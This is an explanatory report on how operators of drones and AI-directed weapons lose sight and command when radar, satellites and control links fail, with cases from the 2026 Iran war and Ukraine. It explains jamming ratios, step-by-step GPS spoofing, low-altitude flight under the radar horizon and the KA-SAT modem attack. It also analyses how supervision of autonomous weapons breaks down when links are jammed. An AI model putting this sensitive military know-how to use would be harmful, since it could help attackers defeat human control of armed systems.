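# Loss of human visibility over AI-directed force when satellite feeds, radar coverage and control links fail

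## What an operator sees, and through which links

Armed forces increasingly fight with uncrewed weapons. The person responsible for one may be a few kilometres away or on another continent, and knows what it is doing only through radar, satellite imagery, its own cameras, and the radio or satellite links that carry pictures to that person and orders to the machine. Weather, breakdowns and enemy jamming can interrupt these. The machine may then keep flying, and in some cases keep attacking, while the person responsible sees an old picture or none.

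AI-directed force means armed systems in which software does some of the searching, target recognition, target assignment or coordination. The term excludes the many drones that do nothing without a pilot at the controls. It includes systems that are not autonomous weapons because their software only suggests targets to a person, who then decides. Governments are investing in AI-directed force. For example, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

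### One strike, from detection to damage assessment

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides a strike on a target that appears at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Airmen call the sequence the kill chain. (These steps come from the edition before the revision of 1 May 2026, which, by the summary in the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), brought in 50 revised definitions and new requirements on civilian harm.)

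Suppose the target is a truck-mounted rocket launcher and the attacking aircraft is an MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven armed drone with a 20-metre wingspan. A pilot flies it and commands the mission, and a sensor operator works the cameras and weapons. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020), one crew near the runway launches the aircraft over a line-of-sight radio link, which works only while nothing stands between antenna and aircraft. A second crew in the continental United States then takes over through a communications satellite and keeps control until it is time to land. The manufacturer GA-ASI's *Predator B MQ 9 Reaper datasheet* lists C-band for the line-of-sight link and Ku-band for the satellite link.

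Three kinds of satellite serve this mission. Communications satellites relay the video and the orders, imaging satellites photograph the ground, and navigation satellites, such as those in GPS, broadcast signals that the aircraft uses to calculate its position. Any one kind can fail while the others keep working, so a commander who hears only that "the satellites are down" doesn't know which of these functions has been lost.

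The strike begins before the Reaper is near the launcher. Intelligence staff choose areas where launchers are likely to appear and point sensors at them, such as an imaging satellite, a radar aircraft or another drone. Under the doctrine, commanders should not task sensors without an idea of what they may collect. If one of the sensors shows a vehicle of about the right size under some trees, the image travels over military networks to an air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air campaign. Staff there nominate the vehicle for a closer look.

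To fix the target, they have to establish what it is and where it is. Under doctrine, they first determine whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of platform it is and, where possible, what its operators intend to do. The Reaper carries infrared and daylight cameras, a laser range finder and a synthetic aperture radar, which uses radar echoes to build a picture of the ground, even through cloud. The aircraft uses satellite navigation to find its own position, then adds a measured direction and distance to locate the target, so an error in its own position carries over into the launcher's coordinates.

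The sensor operator now keeps a camera on the truck while the satellite link carries the video back. If the sensors lose the truck, staff may have to fix its position again, and possibly find it again. A truck that comes out of a tunnel may not be the one that drove in five minutes earlier.

Approval comes next, and it can take longer than any other step. Staff in the operations centre check the target against the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list, estimate the damage to nearby people and property, and choose a weapon. For this they need to know what else is in the area, including their own troops. They use a common operating picture, a shared display that merges reports from many sensors and units. Aircraft, ships and ground units send these reports over data links such as Link 16, a common military radio network, and each symbol on the display is only as current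 as the last report received. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command already uses an AI-assisted display of this kind, Palantir's Maven Smart System.

Then someone orders the attack. U.S. Air Force doctrine requires that the order be sent to the operator and that the operator receive and understand it. In a crewed aircraft, the order then has no further to go. With a Reaper, it must also travel from the crew's ground station through the satellite to the aircraft, and it can fail on either stretch. A laser-guided Hellfire missile or Paveway bomb homes on a spot of laser light, so the aircraft's laser has to stay on the truck until impact. A GBU-38 bomb steers to coordinates with the help of satellite navigation and needs no picture after release, so it will hit the coordinates whether or not the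 truck is still there.

The last step is to check the target again with sensors. The crew's video may show a burning vehicle or only smoke, and staff decide whether to recommend another attack. If the link fails between release and impact, the weapon may well have worked without anyone knowing.

The sequence can involve fewer people. An armed drone that detects a target itself can find and fix it almost at once, and according to the doctrine, approval and attack may then follow without lengthy coordination. The doctrine also advises giving the authority to engage to whichever command post has the best information and direct communications to the operators. That advice assumes that one post has both, but an outage can easily leave one post with the best information and another with the working radio.

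### Three separate losses

"Losing contact" with a drone can mean any of three things, and the operator's options differ a good deal between them.

In sensing loss, the operator loses the view of the surrounding area because radar data, satellite imagery and reports from other aircraft stop arriving. A Reaper drone's own camera may still work, but if it is zoomed in on a truck, it won't show a bus approaching along the next road.

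The operator also sees the drone's onboard video, position, fuel and weapon status, which the drone sends over the downlink. When the downlink fails, the operator loses all of this, although radar or another aircraft may still show where the drone is.

An operator's ability to command a drone depends on the uplink. Link loss is the failure of the uplink, the downlink or both. One direction can fail alone because jamming interferes with receivers, not transmitters. Noise aimed at the drone may stop it from receiving commands while its video still reaches the operator.

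The table works out what follows for an armed drone that a person pilots or supervises. "Outside sensors" means radar, satellites and other aircraft.

| The operator has lost | What still works | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| View of the area | Video and status from the machine; orders to it | Steer, fire or call off an attack, judging by the machine's own camera alone |
| View of the machine | Outside sensors; orders to the machine | Send a recall or an abort, and look for its effect on an outside sensor |
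| Ability to command | Outside sensors; video and status | Watch, warn people nearby, ask another unit to act |
| View of the area and of the machine | Orders to the machine | Send orders blind, with no sign that they arrived |
| View of the area, and command | Video and status | Watch through one camera and pass on warnings |
| View of the machine, and command | Outside sensors | Follow the machine as a radar track, if any radar picks it up; warn others or send another aircraft |
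| All three | Nothing current | Work from the mission plan and the last known position |

The rows describe clean cases. Real links also slow down, drop frames or cut in and out. Spoofing, in which a false navigation signal misleads the aircraft about its own position, fits none of the rows. The downlink may work perfectly and still deliver the wrong position, so the operator can lose track of where the aircraft really is without any warning.

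The table also does not show what the machine does in the meantime, which depends on how much of the decision to attack the operator had already handed over to it.

### Who selects the target, and what that requires of the link

The usual reference for these arrangements is the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive whose definitions matter more here than its rules. The vocabulary is unsettled. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and manufacturers add to the confusion. The GA-ASI data sheet describes the Reaper as "remotely piloted or fully autonomous", where "autonomous" presumably refers to flying and not to choosing whom to attack.

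In remote piloting, an operator who is not aboard actively controls the platform. This needs the most from the link because video must come down and orders must go up continuously, with little delay. Piloting stops if either direction fails.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Software may find candidates, rank them, time the shot and steer the weapon through its last seconds of flight (terminal guidance), as long as the operator chooses the target. The link has to work until the weapon receives that choice, but the attack can continue if the link fails afterwards. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group but a model of tank is not, so an operator who tells a weapon to hit any tank of a certain type within an area has left the selection to software.

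Homing missiles that need no guidance from the crew after launch ("fire and forget") are close to this boundary, especially those whose seekers lock on to a target only after launch. The Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected target will be in the seeker's field of view when the seeker switches on. The crew's choice of target is then only as reliable as the information behind it. If the targeted launcher has left and an ambulance has parked in its place, a missile that locks on after launch may lock on to the ambulance.

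Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It needs no link after activation, though a commander may still want one.

"Human on the loop" means that a person watches an autonomous weapon and can stop it. The directive's term is "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", and its test is whether the operator can end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons, so a weapon that loses its supervisor can still do everything it could do before. A semi-autonomous weapon that works as designed has to wait for an operator to select a new target. The earlier edition of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required this of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms when communications fail.

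### Why a supervisor needs both directions

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the loop metaphor, distinguishes monitoring, which brings information to the human, from control, which sends instructions to the machine. The phrase "in the loop" tends to merge the two. The paper's examples are mostly civilian, but monitoring corresponds to the downlink and control to the uplink. An operator with only a downlink can see a mistake happen but cannot intervene, while one with only an uplink can stop the system but cannot tell when to do so. The US directive covers both functions by requiring feedback on system status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

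A supervisor can stop a particular shot only if *d* + *h* + *u* is shorter than the time between the machine's selection of a target and the last moment at which an order could still prevent the attack. Here *d* is the delay on the downlink, *h* is the time a person needs to understand the picture and decide, and *u* is the delay on the uplink. If either link fails, its delay becomes infinite and the supervisor cannot stop the shot. Even with perfect links, *h* may be too long. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) surveyed existing weapons for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. They found that most of those that could acquire and engage targets by themselves were defensive systems, meant to fire autonomously only when people could not respond in time. Realistically, the supervisor of such a system can only stop further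 shots after a bad first one.

As Wilson and colleagues note, being *on* the loop usually means that a human could intervene but does not have to. The supervisor's silence therefore counts as permission. A weapon receives no message when its supervisor is satisfied or when a jammer is blocking the link, and it will behave the same way in both cases unless its designers have made it check that the link is working. Under remote piloting or semi-autonomous control, by contrast, silence from the operator authorises no new attack.

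### Autonomy as an answer to jamming

An enemy can defeat a remotely piloted drone by jamming its link instead of shooting it down. The obvious remedy is onboard software that lets the drone finish its task alone, which makes jamming a main reason for giving weapons autonomy. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported in 2017 that military planners also hoped for speed, accuracy, persistence, reach and coordination, and expected to save on manpower. Unlike most of these benefits, resistance to jamming has value only when the link is lost.

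The jamming that makes autonomy useful can also stop the supervisor from seeing what the weapon is doing. A commander may approve an autonomous weapon on the understanding that someone will watch it, then send it where nobody can. This conflict is not inevitable. A drone whose receiver is jammed may still be able to send video to its operator, and software that only navigates, or steers the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen, takes over much less than software that chooses the target.

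Limits set in advance are another partial answer. Loitering weapons circle over an area until they find something to attack. In 2017, they were the only offensive weapons Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of that could acquire and engage targets autonomously. People set the loitering time, area and category of target before launch. Jamming does not remove these limits, but they depend on what the planners knew at launch. If a column of refugees enters the area an hour later, the operator needs a working link to find out and to send the weapon an order.

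## How radar and satellite coverage is lost

Someone has to notice the refugees before anyone can send that order, and the weapon's own camera may be pointing elsewhere. Radars and satellites provide most of the wider view. A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes to find the distance and direction of an aircraft or missile every few seconds, at night and through cloud. An imaging satellite can photograph places that no radar can reach, but only as it passes over. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of missile launches.

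General Stephen Whiting, the head of U.S. Space Command, told senators in March 2026 that losing space systems would "immediately and materially" affect the ability of US forces to fight, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Leaders Say Nuclear Forces, Space Domain Paramount to National Security* (2026). Forces can lose coverage when an enemy destroys or jams the equipment, when orbits or weather interrupt the view, or when a supplier stops sending images.

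### The radar horizon

Air-defence radars work at frequencies that travel in nearly straight lines, while the Earth's surface curves away beneath them. However powerful the radar, it cannot detect a target below its horizon. The greatest distance at which it can do so is

*d* ≈ 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

where *d* is in kilometres, *h*₁ is the height of the antenna in metres and *h*₂ is the height of the target. From a height *h* above a sphere of radius *R*, the horizon lies √(2*Rh*) away. Air bends radio waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, about 8,500 km. With *h* in metres, the distance becomes √(17*h*), or 4.12√*h*, kilometres. The formula adds two such distances because the longest clear line between antenna and target just grazes the ground somewhere between them.

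Suppose a radar at a defended site has its antenna 20 m above the ground, and a drone approaches at a height of 50 m. The radar can detect it from 4.12 × (4.47 + 7.07), or about 47.5 km. At 180 km/h the drone covers 3 km a minute, so the defenders have about 16 minutes. If an attack has destroyed this radar and the next one, with an antenna of the same height, is 40 km behind the site, the drone can still be detected 47.5 km from that second radar. But it is then only 7.5 km from the site, which leaves about 2.5 minutes. If the drone flies at 25 m instead, the horizon shrinks to 39 km, and the drone reaches the site before the second radar can detect it.

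These are best cases. Hills block the radar's line of sight, and echoes from the ground hide small targets. The crew must also spend some of the warning time working out what has appeared, and two and a half minutes may not be enough for that.

The radar horizon depends heavily on the height of both the radar and the target. A radar aircraft at 9,000 m has a line of sight to the same drone at 50 m from about 420 km away. The 20 m antenna on the ground has a line of sight to a ballistic missile 100 km up from about 1,300 km away. A country can therefore have good radar coverage against ballistic missiles and very little against low-flying drones.

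### How an enemy disables a radar

Radars are hard to protect because radio waves have to get in and out. "You can't just pile up a bunch of concrete around the radar," the missile-defence analyst Tom Karako said in ABC News' *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck* (2026). Certain missiles can also home in on the waves a radar emits. An attacker can target a large fixed radar without those emissions, using coordinates from a commercial satellite image. The defence news site TWZ argues in *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* that a small drone with a grenade-sized charge could put such a radar's antenna out of action for a very long time.

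Jamming is less permanent, because coverage returns when the jamming stops. A transmitter drowns the radar's echoes in noise, so the crew may learn the direction of the jammer but not the distance of anything behind it. The jammer also gives away its position as long as it transmits. *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War*, a study by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, examines more than 35 strike videos that the US military released during the 2026 war with Iran. Two of the targets that US drones helped to destroy appear to be Cobra V8s, Iranian vehicles meant to jam radars. US drones also helped to destroy at least three Iranian radars, so both sides were losing coverage.

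### Gaps between passes, and cloud

Satellites can leave an area unobserved even when they work perfectly. A satellite 555 km up circles the Earth in about 96 minutes and moves over the ground at roughly 7 km per second. If its sensor can point up to 500 km ahead and 500 km back, it can observe a given place for less than two and a half minutes per pass. By the next orbit the Earth has turned 24 degrees, which shifts the satellite's path some 2,700 km at the equator, so a single satellite may not be able to observe the same place again for many hours. Operators deploy dozens of satellites to shorten the gaps, but an enemy who knows the orbits can still calculate when to keep a launcher under cover.

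Cloud blocks ordinary cameras, but satellites with synthetic aperture radar can take images through cloud and in darkness. These images are harder to read because a vehicle may appear only as a bright patch, and a moving one may appear in the wrong place. During a week of overcast, analysts still receive pictures but may be less sure what they show.

Early-warning satellites cover the whole region without such gaps, but TWZ notes that the existing ones detect launches and do not track a missile throughout its flight. Defenders need radar to track the rest of the flight. A small propeller-driven drone probably gives off too little heat for these satellites to help much.

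Satellites can also be jammed from the ground. Major General Paul Tedman, head of UK Space Command, said in October 2025 that Russia was trying to jam British military satellites every week, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 4, 2025*. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* reports that disruption of satellite navigation during the Iran war affected about 1,100 vessels near the Strait of Hormuz between 28 February and 30 April.

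### What Iran hit in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran that the US calls Operation Epic Fury. Iran struck back at bases across the region and at radars that support US and allied missile defence. By 18 March, ABC News had counted at least ten radar sites hit by Iranian drones or missiles.

The broadest public survey is a Washington Post analysis, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026). It found 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites, in images taken up to 14 April. Most of the evidence came from pictures released by Iranian state-affiliated media. Reporters checked 128 such pictures against European and commercial satellite images, verified 109, set aside 19 as inconclusive and found no sign of manipulation in any. U.S.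 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, declined to address a detailed summary of the findings. A military spokesperson disputed experts' description of the damage as extensive but gave no specifics.

The best-known case is the AN/FPS-132 in Qatar, a fixed early-warning radar that the United States sold to Qatar in a package worth about $1.1 billion. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed it, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran claims it destroyed US missile tracking radar in Qatar* (2026). Qatar confirmed only that a drone had targeted an early warning radar. A satellite image that the researcher Sam Lair published on 3 March shows debris from the northeastern of the radar's three faces and water left by firefighters. A day later, Massa (2026), in *Iran strikes US radar and communication systems in the Gulf*, still found inconsistencies in the circulating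 images. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the strike had impaired the radar, according to The Yeshiva World's *Iran Has Hit Several Radars That Underpin U.S. Missile Defenses*. Photographs from April show burnt components and wiring, but they don't show whether the radar can be repaired, according to The Aviationist (2026). The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that the radar was damaged, but it doesn't confirm Iran's claim that it was destroyed.

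Several of the other targets belonged to THAAD, a US system that intercepts ballistic missiles near the edge of the atmosphere using a transportable radar, the AN/TPY-2. A US official confirmed the loss of one of these radars in Jordan, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *US THAAD Radar System, Worth $300 Million, Obliterated By Iran*. The table lists the remaining sites. A radome is the dome that protects an antenna from the weather.

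| Site | What officials or imagery confirm | What Iran claimed, or what remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Muwaffaq Salti Air Base, Jordan | Destruction of an AN/TPY-2, by a US official's account in NDTV; a Jordanian source told ABC News it was damaged | Iranian sources claimed this hit early, when Massa knew of no evidence for it |
| Al Ruwais and Al Sader, United Arab Emirates | Imagery shows strikes on the sites of two Emirati THAAD radars | How badly the strikes damaged the radars themselves |
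| Prince Sultan Air Base, Saudi Arabia | Smoke on 1 March from a building that had housed an AN/TPY-2 in January; later, the wreck of an E-3 Sentry radar aircraft | Whether the building still held a radar |
| Camp Arifjan and Ali al-Salem Air Base, Kuwait | Damaged radomes at both; Kuwait confirmed those at Arifjan to ABC News | What equipment each radome covered |
| US Fifth Fleet headquarters, Bahrain | Video of a drone hitting a radome; imagery points to satellite communications terminals | Early online claims that the target was an AN/TPS-59 radar |
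| Al Udeid Air Base, Qatar | Damage to two satellite communications sites, in the Post's analysis | How much traffic the base lost |

Observers can easily mistake the loss of a satellite terminal for the loss of a radar, because a radome looks much the same over either. ABC News describes the Bahrain equipment as radar, while TWZ and The Space Review identify it as satellite terminals, so the count of ten radar sites may be slightly too high. The distinction matters to a drone crew because a broken terminal can cut the link that carries video and orders while every radar in the region keeps working.

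On 23 July the Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed another THAAD radar in Jordan, along with a Patriot air-defence system and a short-range C-RAM radar, according to Al Bawaba's *Iran destroys U.S. C-RAM radar, THAAD, Patriot system in Jordan* (2026). Iran is the only source for these claims. They could be true, since its early claim about the Jordanian base turned out to be right, but Iran went further than the evidence when it said "destroyed" in the Qatari case.

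### Were US forces "operating blind"?

The phrase spread after the strike on the Qatari radar. Madhyamam's *Iran damages $1.1 billion radar system in Qatar* traces it to the commentator Brian Allen and quotes the retired US colonel Douglas Macgregor as writing, "They took our eyes." Neither man was speaking for the US military.

Qatar's own figures are evidence against the literal claim. *Ministries of Defense, Interior, Foreign Affairs* (2026), an early statement from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, already mentions the drone aimed at the radar and reports 63 missiles intercepted. The ministry's later letter to the United Nations, *Qatar Sends Identical Message to UN, UNSC Concerning Iranian Attack* (2026), raises this to 81, out of 92 detected by the morning of 1 March. Unless the first count was out of date when it was published, the defenders intercepted another 18 missiles after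 the strike on the radar.

Other sensors were still working. According to The Yeshiva World's summary of the Journal report, Iran fired a missile towards a base in Turkey, and an American warship shot it down after being alerted by a US radar at Kürecik, in the country's southeast. US warships also carry their own air-defence radars, and Iran's drones could not reach the early-warning satellites. William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, told ABC News that losing one AN/TPY-2 leaves defenders only "partially blinded" because they can combine data from the remaining radars.

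US crews could also still see their targets inside Iran. The strike videos that FPRI examined appear to come mostly from Reapers, whose cameras do not depend on a radar in Qatar. Reapers are remotely piloted, so the videos provide little evidence of how an autonomous weapon would have performed. Experts who spoke to the Post did not think the Iranian attacks had significantly limited the US bombing campaign.

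There is some evidence of a serious loss of radar coverage in the Emirates, but it is limited. ABC News calculated from Emirati government figures that about 5% of incoming missiles and drones got through until 9 March, and 25% on 10 March. The Emirates then stopped publishing complete data, and one day's figure doesn't establish a trend. The jump is also hard to attribute to radar damage, because imagery shows that two radar sites there were damaged in the first days of the war, more than a week earlier.

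Responsible Statecraft's *Iran wipes out US-Israeli radars & sensors, changing course of war* argues more broadly that Israel and the United States may not have detected some Iranian attacks in time. Missiles reached Dimona, near Israel's main nuclear facilities, and destroyed or damaged valuable aircraft at Prince Sultan. The article reasons that the two countries would surely have used scarce interceptors to protect such targets if they had seen the missiles coming. Late detection is possible, but defenders can also miss a missile they have detected, and they were running short of interceptors. By one estimate that the Post cites, US forces had used 53% of their prewar THAAD interceptors and 43% of their Patriots by 8 April. Public interception figures can't settle the question, since they leave out any missile that nobody detected and that fell somewhere harmless.

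US forces still had some radar coverage, but they had fewer radars and probably less warning in some places. The loss most likely to matter against drones was that of the E-3 Sentry radar aircraft at Prince Sultan, after an Iranian strike on 27 March. Such an aircraft can detect a low-flying drone from hundreds of kilometres away, while a ground radar can detect one only within about 50 kilometres. There is no public figure for how many minutes of warning the region lost as a result.

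Senior US officers have described the damage as real but have not said that it left their forces unable to see. In May, Brigadier General Christopher Fernengel of the Space Force said that for the first time an enemy had "targeted and destroyed" US space capabilities, according to Breaking Defense's *Epic Fury highlighted Space Force needs for distributed ops, EW sites* (2026). The known damage was to equipment on the ground, not to satellites. In August, Whiting told reporters that "if you have fixed infrastructure, it will be targetable" by an opponent with long-range missiles or one-way attack drones, according to Defense One's *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’* (2026). He noted that Iran, a medium-sized military power, was choosing to use its weapons against space and missile defence targets, and said that protection would have to evolve.

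### When the supplier withholds the pictures

Military forces can lose access to satellite images even when the satellites are working. In March 2025 the US government paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine and, as part of the pause, suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government portal for commercial satellite images. Maxar, one of the suppliers, confirmed the suspension at the time. The satellites kept working and the United States kept its own access, but Ukraine's forces lost one of their sources of recent images for planning strikes and checking the results. On 11 March Washington agreed to lift the pause on intelligence sharing.

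Less than two weeks into the 2026 war in the Middle East, Planet and Vantor (the new name of Maxar's imagery business) agreed to US government requests to limit, delay or withhold publication of images of the region, according to the Post. Planet first imposed a 14-day delay and later withheld from its online platform everything captured after 8 March. Vantor would not share images of US military locations. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which describes an essay by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, notes that Vantor has said it was following its own policy. The US government is the largest customer of both companies, so its requests are difficult to refuse.

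The restrictions were meant to stop Iran from using the images to choose targets. US forces have their own satellites, and there is no sign that the restrictions reduced what they could see. Journalists, researchers and humanitarian organisations lost the most. Ballinger and Toombs found that the restricted areas also included Gaza and southern Lebanon, where outside observers had used such images to check what had happened to civilians. Planet had restored part of its coverage by November.

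Iran probably didn't lose much because of the restrictions. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese companies, soon offered images of the same places. According to The Space Review, the US government announced sanctions in May on three Chinese companies over imagery that had helped Iran, and Russia very likely supplied some as well. Partly because of the restrictions, anyone who wanted to know what Iran had hit at US bases had to rely largely on pictures released by Iranian news agencies.

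### Russian satellites near a radar satellite

Ukraine's access to satellite images also depends on the safety of the satellites. ICEYE, a Finnish-American company, supplies Ukraine's military with images from its fleet of small radar satellites. Between 14 and 20 May 2026, Russia moved five recently launched military satellites into the same orbital plane as one of ICEYE's satellites, ICEYE-X36, according to Asia Times. The move changed the tilt of the Russian satellites' orbits by 0.8 degrees. At that height, this requires a change in velocity of about 105 metres per second, far more than routine corrections use, so the move was almost certainly deliberate.

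Reports differ on how close the Russian satellites came to the radar satellite in May. Meduza's *Four Russian military satellites came within 13 kilometers of a radar satellite* gives the distance in its title, while Supercluster cites an estimate of 43 km for one satellite, Cosmos 2614, on 29 May.

The second approach, in October, was much closer. *‘The West can’t stop me’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Cosmos 2612 spent more than two weeks manoeuvring towards ICEYE-X36 and then shadowed it, at one point from about 500 metres. The US government complained at the United Nations that this behaviour was "consistent with on-orbit weapons operations". Jonathan McDowell, who tracks satellites and writes on the history of spaceflight, believes it was the first time one active satellite had closed in on another in low orbit without permission from the second satellite's owner.

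Russia has not disclosed what Cosmos 2612 is for. A satellite at that distance might inspect its neighbour, jam it or damage it, and the neighbour's owner cannot easily tell which it is preparing to do. Russia warned in 2022 that commercial satellites serving Ukraine might become legitimate targets. But ICEYE-X36 is one of more than 44 satellites in its fleet, so losing it alone would shrink the fleet by only about 2%.

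An attacker might do better to target ground stations than satellites. Lieutenant General Rick Zellmann, Whiting's deputy, made this point about far larger fleets in August, according to Defense Daily's *SPACECOM Officials See Use For, And Threat From, Space Fires*. He said nobody is likely to shoot down 10,000 satellites one by one, but their traffic passes through a small number of ground stations, and a cheap one-way attack drone can destroy one of those.

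## How contact between operator and machine is lost

Attacks on ground equipment, such as Iran's in the Gulf, can cut off a crew's video and orders. Contact can also fail while every antenna is intact. An enemy can jam the link, imitate its signals or break into the network behind it. The network may crash on its own or receive more traffic than it can carry, and the company that runs it can cut off a customer by changing a setting.

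A crew often can't tell which of these has happened, because a frozen picture looks much the same in each case. The cause still matters, since a pilot may be able to fly out of range of a jammer but can do nothing about a company's servers.

When a satellite relays the link, orders and video each travel up to the satellite and back down. "Uplink" still means the whole path of the orders, and "downlink" the whole path of the video.

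### Jamming

A jammer's success depends mainly on how strong its noise is at the receiver compared with the wanted signal. In free space, with nothing in the way and with equal frequency and bandwidth, the ratio is

*J*/*S* = (*P*ⱼ*G*ⱼ / *P*ₜ*G*ₜ)(*R*ₜ / *R*ⱼ)²

where *J* is the jamming power that arrives at the receiver and *S* is the power of the wanted signal there. *P*ⱼ and *P*ₜ are the powers of the jammer and of the wanted transmitter. *G*ⱼ and *G*ₜ are their antenna gains, which measure how strongly each antenna concentrates its power towards the receiver. *R*ⱼ and *R*ₜ are the distances from the jammer and from the wanted transmitter to the receiver.

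The distance is squared because a transmitter's power spreads over a sphere, which has area 4π*R*² at distance *R*. A receiver twice as far away therefore collects a quarter as much power. The receiver's own antenna drops out of the formula if it is equally sensitive in both directions.

Suppose an operator sends orders with a 1 W transmitter to a drone 10 km away, and a 10 W jammer stands 2 km from the drone. With equal antenna gains, the jammer's signal reaches the drone (10/1) × (10/2)² = 250 times as strong as the operator's, or about 24 dB stronger (10 log₁₀ 250). The jammer's greater power accounts for a factor of 10, and its shorter distance for the other factor of 25.

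The same jammer interferes less with the video. If it stands 2 km beyond the drone, it is 12 km from the operator's antenna. With a 1 W video transmitter on the drone, the jammer-to-signal ratio at the operator's end is 10 × (10/12)², or about 7, which is 36 times lower than at the drone. Hills and buildings usually reduce it further, because the jammer and the operator are both near the ground. A jammer close to the target therefore tends to break the uplink first, leaving the operator with a clear picture from a drone that no longer responds to the controls.

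The design of the link can reverse that order. Engineers protect a link by spreading its signal over a much wider band than the data need, in a pattern stored in the receiver. Spreading the signal by a factor of 1,000 lets the link tolerate up to 1,000 times as much noise, or 30 dB, so it could in principle survive the 24 dB in the example. Commands need perhaps 10 kilobits per second, which takes about 10 MHz of radio spectrum when spread this much. Video at 4 megabits per second would take about 4 GHz, far more than a drone is likely to get. Video is therefore harder to protect and may fail while commands still get through.

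When the video fails, an analogue picture fills with static, while a digital one breaks into blocks, freezes on the last good frame and then goes black. The frozen frame is the most misleading, because for a few seconds an operator can mistake a still picture of an empty road for live video.

An enemy can jam a satellite link at either end. The drone's satellite antenna points upwards, so it picks up less noise from a jammer on the ground. Noise aimed at the satellite's receiver can disrupt every user of the same channel, including crews far from the fighting.

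### Spoofing

Jamming is easier to notice than spoofing, which usually involves imitating the signals of navigation satellites. These satellites are about 20,000 km up, and their signals are so faint on arrival that a small transmitter nearby can easily overpower them.

A careful spoofer first copies the genuine signals closely, raises its power until the drone's receiver locks on to the copies, and then gradually shifts their timing. The receiver calculates its distance from each satellite from how long the signal took to arrive. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so shifting one satellite's signal by a microsecond changes the calculated distance by 300 metres.

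Both links still work, so the operator has smooth video, a working control stick and a plausible but wrong position on the map.

Spoofing can be worse than a lost link. A crew that loses its link knows it and can warn others or ask another aircraft to look, and the drone can start its lost-link behaviour. Spoofing may neither alert the crew nor trigger that behaviour. The crew may steer the drone off course by "correcting" an error that doesn't exist, and the drone's target coordinates will also be wrong. The best clue may be a mismatch between the camera picture and the map, which is hard to notice over open desert or sea.

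The most famous claim of this kind concerns the RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth drone that Iran captured in December 2011. Iranian television showed an aircraft that looked largely intact. An unnamed Iranian engineer told *The Christian Science Monitor* that month that specialists had jammed the control link, which forced the drone onto autopilot. He said they then fed it false GPS signals so that it would land in Iran while its navigation system showed it at its base in Afghanistan. President Obama confirmed that the United States had asked for the drone back, but US officials blamed its loss on a malfunction.

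The aircraft's condition is some evidence for Iran's account, since a drone that falls out of control from a great height seldom lands in one piece. The engineer attributed the damage to its underside to a difference of a few metres in altitude between the real base and the landing place. But military GPS receivers can use encrypted signals that are very hard to imitate, and an aircraft of this kind would normally also carry inertial sensors, which track its movement without any outside signal. The small helicopter drone that a University of Texas team took over by spoofing in 2012 relied on unencrypted civilian GPS. Iran's account is possible, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. If it is true, the crew would have seen a dead link while the drone followed its return-to-base programming to the wrong place.

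### Cyberattack

An intruder can attack the network that carries the signals without interfering with the signals themselves. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled much of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service in Europe run by the American company Viasat. They got in through a misconfigured remote-access system, reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems, and sent commands that overwrote essential data in the modems' memory. Tens of thousands of modems stopped working, although the satellite was unharmed. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States later attributed the attack to Russia.

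A modem in this state neither sends nor receives. The user sees an ordinary "offline" message, which doesn't indicate an attack. Waiting doesn't restore the connection, and Viasat shipped about 30,000 replacement modems to its distributors.

There is no public evidence that Ukraine lost control of an armed drone because of the attack. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, at first called it a huge loss of communications, but later said that the military had mainly used landlines and kept satellites as a backup. The clearest effect on machines was in Germany, where the manufacturer Enercon lost remote access to about 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept generating electricity under automatic control, but nobody could monitor them remotely.

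### Outages and congestion

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, failed worldwide for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025. The company blamed internal software that runs the core of the network. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that the service was down along the entire front. He said crews carried out combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance.

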